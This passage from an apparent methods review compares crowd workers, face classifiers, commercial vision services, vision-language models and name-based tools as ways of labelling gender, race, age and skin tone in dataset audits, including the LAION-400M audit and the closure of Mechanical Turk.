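A usable label costs more than the price per picture, because some pictures never receive one. In the occupation images that Celis and Keswani collected, only 61 per cent received a gender label, so at $0.125 per picture, each labelled picture would have cost about $0.20. Labelling more attributes also takes more time, particularly if workers see each picture again. For PHASE, workers labelled age and gender in one round and skin tone and ethnicity in another, which made quality easier to control.

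Ten seconds is realistic for a quick judgement from a short list, but not for careful work. *Skin Deep* paid each person $8.50 for about half an hour's work, which involved going through a tutorial, answering questions about themselves and marking a range of possible skin tones for six pictures. That is $17 an hour and about $1.42 per judgement, compared with 4 cents in the example above. A pilot with a few dozen workers is the best way to find out how long a task takes.

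Wages vary considerably between studies. Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, paid €10 an hour on both Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many Mechanical Turk clients paid by the task, typically a few cents. Three cents for ten seconds' work comes to $10.80 an hour, but a worker who spends as long looking for tasks as doing them earns half that. Kauffman, who relied on the site as a full-time job, writes that a handful of institutions adopted fair-pay guidelines but that the work was usually underpaid. The price of old, very cheap audits may therefore be a poor guide to what a fairly paid one costs now.

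### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk, which had run since 2005, on 30 September 2026 (*Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Many of the labels in this field came from the platform. Its workers labelled PHASE, most of the pictures in *Skin Deep*, and FairFace, the set of face photographs with seven race groups. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) also used it for *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, the University of Washington study behind the CEO figures.

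The closure also affects researchers who never used the site directly. Amazon withdrew the Mechanical Turk workforce from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, its services for data labelling and human review of model output. Anyone whose labelling software sends jobs there has to find other workers.

The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as rivals that now recruit such workers. According to the article, these newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks for a few cents. Switching to them probably means a much larger bill for a researcher who relied on three-cent tasks, but changes little except the fee for one who already paid $15 an hour.

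Old crowd-labelled studies are hard to repeat. Suppose a researcher downloads today's image results for the occupations that Kay and colleagues studied, has a new crowd label them, and finds a larger share of women. The search results may have changed, or the new workers may label ambiguous pictures differently. Researchers can no longer hire from the original pool of workers to find out which, or select workers by the Masters status that some studies used. The best remedy is to have the new crowd also label a random sample of the old images. If its labels match the old ones, the change is in the search results. This only works if somebody kept the images and the individual answers. Amazon will keep clients' transaction histories online until 28 January 2027, so researchers with old projects on the site should save their records before then.

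### Workers who use language models

The quality of Mechanical Turk's labels was in doubt well before it closed. The Next Web cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, which estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers used AI models to do a task that involved summarising text.

That figure doesn't apply directly to labelling photographs. A worker can save minutes by having a model write a summary, but clicking "woman" is quicker than uploading a picture to a chatbot. However, models have become much better at describing images since 2023, and a worker could automate the whole job with a browser extension. Workers are probably most likely to use models for slow tasks, such as inferring someone's age from a long series of posts.

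When workers pass on a model's answers, their labels are no longer independent, which harms an audit. If 33 per cent of workers passed on answers from the same model, at least two of the three workers would be doing so for about 25 per cent of the pictures. If 46 per cent did, the figure would be 44 per cent. The model's answer would win the majority vote for those pictures, and the researcher would have paid human wages for the output of an attribute classifier of unknown accuracy. Agreement between workers would also rise, making the labels look more reliable.

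Check questions do little to catch workers who use a model to label pictures, because a good model passes them. A more useful test is to run a few popular models on a sample of hand-labelled pictures and find their mistakes. A worker who makes the same unusual mistakes as a model is probably using it.

### Gender, age and ethnicity

Kay and colleagues took the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. Three workers in the United States recorded whether each image showed women, men, children or people of unknown gender, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped images without a majority label, and dropped an occupation if fewer than 80 per cent of its images had a majority label.

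Only two occupations failed that test, "baker" and "firefighter". For "firefighter", workers reached a majority on just 64 per cent of images. Most of the pictures were dark silhouettes of people in uniform, and some workers labelled them "male" anyway. If more workers had done so, the majority vote would have recorded a stereotype as data, in a study designed to detect that same stereotype in the search results.

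Kay and colleagues excluded hairdressers because most of those pictures showed both a hairdresser and a client. They decided against asking workers which person had the job, since workers would have had to judge whether a man or a woman looked like a hairdresser. This and other exclusions left 45 occupations. They estimated that in an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, women would make up about 45 per cent of the images, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 38.9 to 48.2.

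The study had no independent labels to check the workers' answers against, so it shows that workers mostly agreed about gender but not whether they were right. The filtering makes the result more credible, but it also means the 45 per cent applies to occupations whose pictures were easy to label.

PHASE allows a comparison between attributes. It covers 35,347 people in Google's Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned web images. A detection program found the people, the researchers removed bad detections by hand, and three workers labelled each person. For the demographic questions, workers saw only the cropped figure, so that the surroundings wouldn't influence them. These figures come from the training part of the collection:

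| Attribute | Choices, besides "unsure" | All three workers agree | At least two agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92.5% | 99.6% | 0.89 |
| Age | 5 | 48.8% | 97.2% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 50.9% | 90.1% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 6 | 27.1% | 86.3% | 0.24 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 2 | 80.0% | 99.4% | 0.59 |

With three workers labelling each person, almost everyone gets a majority label for age, but nearly half of those labels are decided by a vote of two to one. Many of these would presumably change with three different workers. When skin tone is divided into six types, 14 per cent of people have no majority label. Both age and skin tone therefore need more than three judgements per person or broader categories.

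Even the moderate agreement on ethnicity may make the labels look more reliable than they are. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* suggests that the workers agreed partly because they had similar backgrounds, since 74 per cent of the 84 people who answered its survey came from the United States. Workers in Brazil might agree with one another just as often but choose different labels.

### Skin tone

Groh and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of experts, crowds and software. Three dermatologists independently assigned Fitzpatrick types to 320 textbook pictures of skin conditions. The two crowds labelled the same pictures, and so did an algorithm that calculates the Individual Typology Angle from pixel colour. The table shows how closely each set of labels matched the individual dermatologists' labels.

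| Labels | Exact match | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| Algorithm | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

The algorithm did worst even though the researchers had tuned its cut-off points to fit the experts' labels. Backgrounds and clothing can cause errors, such as when it classifies white underwear as skin. Its original categories came from more than 35,000 measurements, all of people of European ancestry, according to *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*.

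The crowds look as good as the experts, but Scale AI's result would be too expensive for an ordinary audit to reproduce. It used an average of 489 judgements per picture, which would cost about $20 a picture at the wage and speed used above. Groh and colleagues therefore tested smaller crowds by drawing random subsets of those judgements and correlating their average with one dermatologist's labels. Three judgements gave a correlation of 0.74, twelve gave 0.84, and twenty-four added only another 0.02. Going from three to twelve raises the price from $0.125 to $0.50 a picture, which is probably worth it for skin tone, but going beyond twelve rarely is.

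Correlation is also a poor measure for an audit, because it stays high even if a crowd rates everyone one type too light. Scale AI and Centaur both labelled Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of 16,577 dermatology images, and 85 per cent of their labels were within one type of each other. But Scale AI's crowd put 18 per cent of the images in the lightest type, and Centaur's put 34 per cent there. The differences did not cancel out, because 2,400 images were type II for Scale AI and type I for Centaur, and only 291 were the other way round. Merging the types into a lighter and a darker half narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The darker half made up 30 per cent of the collection according to one crowd and 23 per cent according to the other.

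Two reputable suppliers gave shares that differed by seven percentage points on a simple light-or-dark split, while the margin of error from sampling would be less than one point for 16,577 images.

Groh and colleagues also examined when experts are worth paying for. They asked the three dermatologists to label 70 images on which the crowds were within one type of each other and 70 on which they were further apart. On the first set, the crowds correlated with the experts as well as the experts did with one another. On the second, the experts' correlations with one another fell to between 0.59 and 0.66, and the crowds' correlations with them ranged from 0.32 to 0.63. Sending experts only the images on which the crowds differed by more than one type would have meant reviewing 1,365 images. This method catches images that confuse one crowd, but not a tendency that both crowds share.

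Workers can find some errors if the task lets them comment. Centaur's workers flagged 17 of the 320 textbook images, and for 12 of those they insisted that the first dermatologist's label was wrong. For five of the 12, the second dermatologist and both crowds agreed that the label was off by one type.

Skin colour seems to be easier to rate in photographs of faces than in dermatology images. In *Skin Deep*, each of the 165 people rated only one of the two kinds, and those who rated faces agreed more with one another. A face may help raters allow for the lighting, but it also reveals a person's apparent race, and they may be judging that instead of the colour of the skin. The choice between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales made no significant difference to agreement. Raters were generally surer of their own answers, giving narrower ranges, when the scale ran from dark to light. An audit that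 compares two collections should therefore use the same task layout for both.

Schumann and colleagues, who used the ten-tone Monk scale, also recommend more than the usual three judgements per image. They advise ten, two from workers in each of five geographic regions, if the lighting is poor or unknown. For well-lit images, five are probably enough. They trained their workers first and showed them the whole photograph beside the face so that the workers could allow for the lighting.

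Experts are not the right standard for everything. In the pilot by Schumann and colleagues, the dermatologists they interviewed tended to assess the skin beneath a person's clothes, as they would with a patient, while photographers judged what was visible. The researchers chose the photographers because they wanted to know how people appear to others.

Raters can also be consistent and still disagree with the people they rate. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three annotators from a research project rated cropped images of the foreheads and cheeks of 90 hospital patients, who had also rated themselves. Each annotator's repeated ratings agreed well, but weighted kappa between two annotators was as low as 0.29 on the Fitzpatrick scale. The annotators rated light-skinned patients darker, and dark-skinned patients lighter, than the patients rated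 themselves.

Chance would produce some of this pull towards the middle. The patients rated themselves without a mirror, and anyone who happened to choose too extreme a tone would get a more moderate rating from somebody else. Still, an audit with such raters would find fewer people at both ends of the scale than self-reports would, and adding more raters with the same habit would not change that.

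### Whether the labeller's background matters

Researchers usually know little about the people who label their data. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) points out that clients often choose workers by quality scores and give little attention to their social background, although background shapes subjective judgements. Crowds can be demographically skewed in ways that matter for an audit. In *Skin Deep*, 84 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers were White. Only 14 per cent of the workers surveyed for PHASE placed themselves in the darker half of the Fitzpatrick scale.

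The evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect demographic labels is strongest for skin tone labels and the annotators' region. Schumann and colleagues had five workers in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rate the skin tone in every image. The ratings were very consistent within each country, with a reliability of 0.86 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They differed systematically between countries, both on the studio photographs and on 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large collection of web photographs.

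The cause of the difference is less clear. Schumann and colleagues used region as a stand-in for culture and experience, but they did not test whether the language of the task had an effect. The differences were small enough that the median of all 25 ratings stayed close to Ellis Monk's own. For an audit, mixing annotators from different regions is a sensible precaution even without knowing the cause.

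A labeller's own skin tone may matter less. *Skin Deep* asked its raters to place themselves on the scale and found only a very weak, statistically non-significant tendency to rate others as closer to their own skin tone. However, few of the raters had dark skin, even after the researchers recruited twelve more people to make the group less White, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

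Haliburton and colleagues found clear effects of ethnicity in two other labelling tasks. They had 98 people from seven ethnic groups look at portraits and guess each person's income. The guesses varied with the labeller's ethnicity and even more with the ethnicity of the person in the portrait. Then 210 Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in street scenes, and their accuracy also differed between ethnic groups. But neither task asked for anyone's gender, race, skin tone or age. A portrait contains no direct evidence of income, so people have to rely on stereotypes, whereas they can see at least some evidence of skin tone. The results are a reason to test demographic labels for the same effect, but they don't show that it occurs there.

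Such a test is inexpensive if the researcher plans for it. The PHASE workers answered questions about their age, gender, nationality and skin tone, and the project published their anonymised answers alongside every individual label. Anyone can now check whether, say, workers in India and the United States label the same faces differently. If an audit publishes only the majority labels, nobody can make that check later, and researchers can't go back to question the same workers now that Mechanical Turk has closed.

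## Labelling people in images with a trained model

A trained model can label a million photographs in a few hours, applying the same procedure to every one. The attribute classifier needs other software to find the people in each picture, and the researcher has to decide which people are too small to judge and how to calculate each group's share from the individual labels. Each of these steps can change the result.

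### From a photograph to a count

A detector is a model that draws a box around each person or face and gives each box a confidence score. If the researcher accepts low scores, the detector finds more people but also puts more boxes around things that aren't people. In their audit of LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues accepted any score of at least 0.25. One person then checked 200 images. The boxes were right in 82.5 per cent of the images. Another 10 per cent had a box around an object, and 7.5 per cent had at least one person without a box.

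When a detector misses people, it biases the measured share of each group only if it misses some groups more often than others. Girrbach and colleagues tested for this on PHASE and on FACET, another set of photographs in which people had checked the boxes by hand. The detector did slightly better on men and White people in PHASE, and slightly better on women and darker-skinned people in FACET. These differences were small and inconsistent, so they probably had little effect on the shares.

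The choice between detecting faces and detecting whole people matters more. An earlier project found 50 million faces in LAION-400M, a quarter of the number of people Girrbach and colleagues kept. Detecting whole bodies includes people with their backs to the camera, but the classifier's labels can then depend on clothing.

The next step is to drop people who are too small to judge. To find a cut-off, Girrbach and colleagues shrank pictures of 1,286 people from PHASE in steps and compared a model's gender labels with the human ones. At 30 pixels on the shorter side, the model still matched 90 per cent of the human labels. This cut-off removed 76.9 million of the 276.8 million boxes. The audit therefore leaves out many people in crowds and backgrounds, who may differ from those in the foreground. The test covered only gender. Labelling race probably requires a larger picture, since a standing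 figure 30 pixels wide has a face perhaps a dozen pixels across.

The classifier then gives each remaining person a score for every category, and the highest score becomes the label. If the categories don't include "unclear", the classifier assigns a gender even to blurred figures. Discarding labels with low scores can skew each group's measured share. When Girrbach and colleagues tried it for race, the remaining labels were more precise but the White share went up, so they kept all the labels.

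Finally, the researcher adds up the labels. Counting people is simple, but counting images requires a rule for those that show more than one person. Girrbach and colleagues counted an image as male if at least one person was labelled as a man and nobody was labelled as a woman, even if the gender of some people was unclear. Under this rule, a photograph of one man and three unrecognisable figures counts as male.

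The number of people detected in a dataset can depend heavily on the software used. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, counted the people in ImageNet's best-known subset, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, most of them objects or animals. The InsightFace toolkit found 97,678 people in these photographs. The DEX model, used in an earlier audit by Dulhanty and Wong, found 132,201, or 35 per cent more. Prabhu and Birhane attribute the difference to DEX's higher rate of false detections.

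The two models mostly agreed on which classes contained many people, with a correlation of 0.97. They agreed less on gender and age, with correlations of 0.72 for the gender skew of a class and 0.57 for average age. With the validation images included, InsightFace counted 73,746 men and 26,840 women, so women made up 27 per cent of those with a gender label. Nobody can tell how far off that figure is without human labels for a sample of the faces. Prabhu and Birhane consider gender classification from appearance scientifically flawed, and they acknowledge the moral paradox of using it for an audit.

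### Face classifiers

FairFace is both a set of labelled faces and a classifier trained on them. Its makers took most of the photographs from Flickr, kept faces of at least 50 by 50 pixels, and first labelled 7,125 faces chosen at random. They used these labels to make a rough estimate of each country's racial make-up and decide where to look for more faces. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped collecting from the United States and Europe.

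Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each face, and the makers used the majority label. If all three gave different answers, three more workers labelled the face, and the makers discarded it if these disagreed too. The makers then trained a model on the labels, ran it on the same faces, and rechecked by hand every label that differed from the model's. This must have caught many careless answers, but it missed any mistake that the workers and the model shared. The classifier, a standard image-recognition network called ResNet-34, learned to predict race, gender and age group from the final set of 108,501 faces.

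*FairFace* had workers label 21,000 faces from Twitter, news outlets and pictures of protests to test its classifier on pictures outside its training data. The table gives the results by race, averaged over the three sources. "Correct" means the classifier's label matched the workers' label.

| Group | Race correct | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|
| White | 92.8% | 96.2% |
| Black | 81.5% | 94.7% |
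| East Asian | 76.4% | 90.3% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% | 98.5% |
| Indian | 61.1% | 96.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% | 91.3% |
| Latino | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Everyone | 81.5% | 95.7% |

The overall figure for race is respectable only because most of the faces were White. The classifier gave three out of four Latino people some other label. The workers probably found Latino faces hard to label too, which may explain part of the problem but doesn't make the count any more useful. Gender labels are far more reliable, except for children under ten, 83 per cent of whom the classifier labelled correctly. It chose the right age group for only 54 per cent of people.

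FairFace is more accurate on easier tests. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested it on the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits, and found 97 per cent accuracy for gender and about 90 per cent for race with four groups instead of seven. On another set of faces, it chose the right age group about 86 per cent of the time, and most of its mistakes were between neighbouring groups, such as 20–39 and 40–59. An audit that needs only broad categories can therefore expect more accurate labels.

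### Commercial services

Several large companies have sold gender labels as part of a general image service, and two have stopped. Google removed "man" and "woman" from its Cloud Vision service in February 2020, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* reported Google's reason, which was that nobody can infer a person's gender from their appearance. This is a good reason not to use the labels to decide how to address a customer, but a weaker reason not to use them to audit perceived gender.

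Microsoft stopped offering gender and age estimates to new customers in June 2022 and to existing customers a year later. Its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* mentions the risks of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. Amazon still offers face analysis. Its pricing page, *Amazon Rekognition*, lists the DetectFaces service, whose output has long included an estimated gender and age range. Race estimates are harder to find, and *FairFace* noted in 2019 that most commercial providers had already dropped them after embarrassing errors.

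In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder tested commercial facial analysis services on more than 2,000 Instagram pictures found through hashtags such as #transman and #nonbinary. Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis* reports that the services got the gender of trans men wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and that of non-binary people every time. The services could not classify non-binary people correctly because they had only two labels, one for men and one for women. Since the hashtags record how people describe themselves, the study shows how poorly these services measure self-identified gender.

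A company can change its model or withdraw a label at any time, which makes earlier audits impossible to repeat. Researchers who use FairFace or another open model can avoid this by keeping a copy.

### General vision-language models

Models trained on images and text together can also label people without training for that task. With CLIP, a researcher can compare a face with "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" and use the better match as the label. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested three versions of CLIP on Adience, a common set of test faces, and found that 92 to 96 per cent of the labels were correct. Training an extra classifier on CLIP's output hardly improved accuracy. The weakest version correctly labelled 95 per cent of men but only 90 per cent of women.

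CLIP's accuracy on race varies so much between tests that a single figure means little. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95.3 per cent, almost the same as FairFace's 95.7. *BiasIG* (2026) reports 71.4 per cent. In *EquiSteer* (2026), CLIP matched human labels on only 50 to 55 per cent of images. All three tests used computer-generated people. CLIP's 95.3 per cent comes from pictures made to show one of four races. The researchers left out Middle Eastern and Latino people, whom an audit of real photographs has to count, because classifiers confuse them with other groups.

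Newer vision-language models answer questions in words. The researcher supplies a picture, a question and a fixed list of answers, and can ask about the main person only. *BiasIG* rejected older face classifiers because they can't be restricted in this way and often confuse the main person with people in the background.

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four such models against the self-reported ages and genders in the two Casual Conversations datasets, and against the skin types assigned by observers. A predicted age counted as correct if it was within five years of the reported age, and a predicted skin type if it was within one step of the observers' label on the Fitzpatrick scale.

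| Model | Gender, first dataset | Gender, second dataset | Age, first dataset | Age, second dataset | Skin type, first dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.5% | 54.2% | 63.1% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3n | 98.8% | 94.4% | 51.2% | 52.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 95.9% | 95.0% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 95.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 42.8% | 53.9% |

Gender accuracy was 95 to 99 per cent on the first dataset, but Phi-4 did no better than chance on the second, so a good result on one dataset does not guarantee a good result on another. These participants had also agreed to be filmed, and a blurred person in a scraped photograph is harder to judge.

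The age labels are too poor for most audits. Phi-4 and Qwen answered "30" for 68 per cent of people in their thirties, and were right about only 8 to 13 per cent of people over 70. For skin type, three of the four models did about as well as a model that always answered "type III", which would score 50 per cent if all six types were equally common. All four are small or fast models from 2025, and larger or newer ones may do better.

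Casual Conversations has no race labels, so the evidence on race comes from comparisons with human observers. In *EquiSteer*, two people and GPT-4o sorted computer-generated faces into five races. GPT-4o agreed with one person on about 95 per cent of images and with the other on 83 to 86 per cent, while the two people agreed with each other on only 79 to 80 per cent. *EquiSteer* concludes that GPT-4o is a defensible substitute for human labels. However, GPT-4o's labels seem to reflect one person's view of race more than the other's, and agreement might have been lower with a different pair of people.

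*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports less favourable results. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.715 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and two people, compared with 0.786 between the two people. Gemini tended to label some faces Hispanic that the people considered White, so a count based on its labels would have too many Hispanic people and too few White people. Open models also had difficulty with Latino faces. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 2,000 FairFace photographs and found this problem in every model, for both Latino and Southeast Asian people.

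Models also differ from people in how readily they guess. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared automated gender labels with one person's labels for 140 images. The labels matched for 96.4 per cent of the images. Most of the disagreements were over images with few cues, such as those where the face was hidden, and the person was more willing than the model to guess in these cases.

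Some models refuse to answer, and they may refuse more often for some groups than others. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models to describe people in photographs. Four of them, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2 per cent of the time for any group. Qwen2-VL refused for 51 per cent of Asian people and 35 per cent of Black people. If an audit had the same refusal rates on a collection with equal numbers of both, Asian people would make up only 43 per cent of the two groups' labels. Phi-3.5-Vision refused between 49 and 65 per cent of the time. Girrbach and colleagues nevertheless used that model to label race, with a multiple-choice question that asked for a single letter and allowed "unclear", so refusal rates probably depend a great deal on the wording of the question.

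Elobaid's models never refused an image question, but none of those questions was about race. Models do seem to refuse questions about sexual orientation. The two in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) consistently refused to guess whether the people in a sample of 150 photographs were gay or straight. An auditor loses little from these refusals, because a face is not evidence of sexual orientation.

### The LAION-400M audit

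Girrbach and colleagues had general vision-language models label a sample of people, then used those labels to train two small classifiers, one for gender and one for race. These classifiers labelled all 199.9 million people. They run much faster than the vision-language models, and they learned from the kind of picture that LAION-400M contains, including badly placed boxes with two people in them or none.

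For gender, three models (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) labelled each of three million sampled boxes "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers varied the order of the answers between pictures because models sometimes favour a particular letter. All three models agreed on about 2.2 million boxes. The researchers drew 25,000 pictures for each label from these, but "mixed" was so rare that they accepted agreement between two of the three models for about a quarter of its pictures. They trained the classifier on 80 per cent of the pictures, used 10 per cent to choose its settings, and tested it on the remaining 10 per cent, where it was right 97.2 per cent of the time.

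That figure overstates the classifier's accuracy because the test consists almost entirely of pictures on which all three models agreed. The other 27 per cent of the sample, presumably the harder pictures, were left out. If the classifier were right about 97.2 per cent of the agreed boxes but only 75 per cent of the disputed ones, its accuracy on the whole sample would be 91 per cent. The test's correct answers also came from the three models, so if all three labelled every long-haired man a woman, the classifier would learn the same mistake and the test would count it as correct.

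Tests against human labels avoid the second problem. The classifier matched 95 per cent of the gender labels in PHASE and 90 per cent of those in FACET. Girrbach and colleagues argue that the lower figure is largely due to errors in FACET, and conclude that about 10 per cent of its labels are wrong. Predictions from several other models differed from 10 to 13 per cent of FACET's labels, and when the researchers looked at examples, some of the labels seemed wrong.

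Some of those labels may well be wrong, but the evidence for a 10 per cent error rate is weak. The models learned from similar web pictures and could make the same mistakes, and the examples all came from cases where two models had contradicted the human label. Some showed partly hidden people, for whom neither answer is clearly right. New annotators could settle the question by labelling a random sample of FACET without seeing the old labels or the models' answers.

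Girrbach and colleagues selected the training boxes for the race classifier more strictly. They searched the captions for names of countries and ethnic groups, and took a million boxes for each of seven race categories. They kept a box only if all three models agreed with the caption, which left 33.5 per cent of the boxes in the Black category but only 2.7 per cent of those in the Latino category. The resulting classifier was correct about 87.4 per cent of the time on its own test.

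Latino people were among the easiest to recognise in that test, and the classifier found 91 per cent of them. FairFace had found 25 per cent on outside pictures. The new classifier may be better, but the selection probably explains much of the difference. Many people in pictures with "Mexico" in the caption aren't Latino, so the models were right to reject some of them. But the remaining 2.7 per cent are likely to be people who closely fit a stereotype, so results on them are weak evidence of how the classifier treats everyone else.

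The most useful check compared the classifiers with two people, who labelled 648 images chosen to cover all the gender and race labels. For race, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and was 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with a person almost as well as the two people agreed with each other, which is about as much as anyone can expect. But if the images were split equally among the eight race labels, including "unclear", each label had only about 81 images, too few to measure the error rate for one group precisely.

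The classifier never confused men with women in this check, but it sometimes assigned a gender to people whose gender the annotators considered unclear. Girrbach and colleagues found that in these cases it relied on context, particularly clothing, even when most of the person was hidden. As with a human labeller who infers gender from a nurse's uniform, this matters most when the audit links gender to occupation. Girrbach and colleagues found no severe or systematic errors, but a check of 648 images on varied subjects can't rule out a problem in pictures of a particular occupation.

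In the final labels, 42 per cent of people were men, 35 per cent were women and 23 per cent were mixed or unclear. About 28 per cent were labelled White, roughly four times as many as were labelled Black, the next largest racial group. More than half of all people were labelled "unclear" on race, so the true racial shares depend heavily on who those people are. In the test, the classifier labelled White people "unclear" more often than it did people from other groups, so the White share may be too low. Across the whole collection, though, its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, which could mean that it missed Black people too.

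Girrbach and colleagues also ran their classifiers on CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned web images, and found a similar demographic make-up. This suggests that LAION-400M isn't unusual, but it can't confirm the estimated shares, because the same classifiers would make the same mistakes on both.

After labelling every person, Girrbach and colleagues examined who appears in images whose captions contain one of 63 words about crime. Compared with the collection as a whole, the share of men in these images was 57 per cent higher, that of Black people 51 per cent higher and that of Middle Eastern people 206 per cent higher, while the White share was 22 per cent lower. Some of the difference for Middle Eastern people could come from the classifier. It was trained on pictures with words such as "Iraq" and "Syria" in their captions, so it may have learned to treat a military setting as a sign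 of race.

Girrbach and colleagues used the same labels for their linear fit, which predicts the models' gender bias from the data. The fit accounted for 63 to 64 per cent of the variation across words in two versions of Stable Diffusion, and for 57 to 71 per cent in CLIP, depending on which pictures of women and men they used to measure CLIP's bias. InternVL3 helped to label both the training pictures and Stable Diffusion's output, so shared mistakes might have strengthened the correlation for Stable Diffusion. Such mistakes are less of a worry for CLIP, because the result held up with PHASE's human labels. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

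### What the computing costs

At Amazon's list prices, automated labelling costs far less than crowd annotation. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021) lists $0.001 per image for the first million images a month, and Casha's more recent guide, *AWS Rekognition Pricing*, gives the same starting price. Labelling a million photographs would cost $1,000 at that rate, compared with $125,000 for three crowd judgements of each at the 12.5 cents a picture calculated earlier. For very large orders, AWS cut the price of some services to $0.00025 per image. Labelling each of the 199.9 million people in LAION-400M as a separate picture would therefore cost between $50,000 and $200,000, compared with about $25 million for a crowd.

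Running open models is cheaper still. Girrbach and colleagues don't report what they spent, so the table gives a rough estimate. It assumes the processing speeds and a price of $3 an hour for a rented graphics processor.

| Step | Amount of work | Assumed speed per second | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people | 375.7 million images | 200 | 522 | $1,600 |
| Trial gender labels from one model | 199.9 million boxes | 20 | 2,777 | $8,300 |
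| Labels from three models for training | 30 million answers | 20 | 417 | $1,300 |
| Final gender and race labels | 400 million labels | 1,000 | 111 | $300 |

The total is about $11,500, less than a two-thousandth of the price of having the crowd label gender alone. Even at a tenth of these speeds, the computing would cost less than a hundredth as much as the crowd. The estimate leaves out the researchers' time, failed attempts, and the written description they generated for each person. The descriptions would take far more computing than the labels, but they aren't necessary for a count.

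The human check also takes little time. At ten seconds a judgement, two people can each label the gender of 648 images in less than four hours of combined work.

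## Inferring attributes from names, addresses and writing

Many datasets contain no pictures. A journal's author list contains only names, a bank's customer records also include addresses, and a collection of posts may contain little besides text. First names can suggest gender, surnames and neighbourhoods can suggest race, and word choice can suggest dialect. These clues are easy to process, but they work far better for some groups than for others.

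### Gender from first names

A name-to-gender service looks up a first name in records that include people's gender. If 77 per cent of the Leslies in the records are women, every new Leslie gets a 77 per cent probability of being a woman. Users who want a label usually pick the likelier gender, so they call every Leslie a woman and get 23 per cent of them wrong. The records should come from the same population as the people in the dataset, because Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in Italy. Genderize.io, a popular service, combines records from many countries, while the free gender package for the programming language R uses US Social Security data.

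Language models can also infer attributes from names cheaply. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, paid about $0.45 per thousand names for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared the results of tools that infer demographics from names with people's own answers. They emailed a survey to 139,882 addresses of authors in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 people (14 per cent) took it. Genderize.io got the gender wrong for 4.6 per cent of the scholars whose names it could label. It erred 3.5 times as often for women as for men, which works out at about 7 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men. An audit using its labels would still have put the share of women among these scholars at about 40 per cent, close to the true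 41 per cent.

For some groups the labels were much worse. Genderize.io misgendered 43 per cent of Chinese women and 13 per cent of Chinese men, so in a list of 100 Chinese women and 100 Chinese men it would label only about 70 people as women. This is partly because different Mandarin names can have the same spelling in Latin letters. A masculine name and a feminine name both become "Zhang Wei", and no amount of extra data can separate them afterwards. Language models mostly avoid the problem by not answering. Pipal and colleagues tested 10,000 Chinese given names, many of them ambiguous. Gemini labelled only 28 per cent of the names, and 88 per cent of those labels matched the name's majority gender. Genderize.io labelled 79 per cent, and 70 per cent of those labels matched.

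Like the commercial face services, the tools mislabelled every non-binary person in the survey. The error rate was 57 per cent for transgender scholars, though most of those errors concerned people who are also non-binary, and 8 per cent for transgender men. Accuracy also varied by group in *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022), where first names gave the right gender for 94 per cent of surveyed transit customers but only about 87 per cent of those with Black and Asian names.

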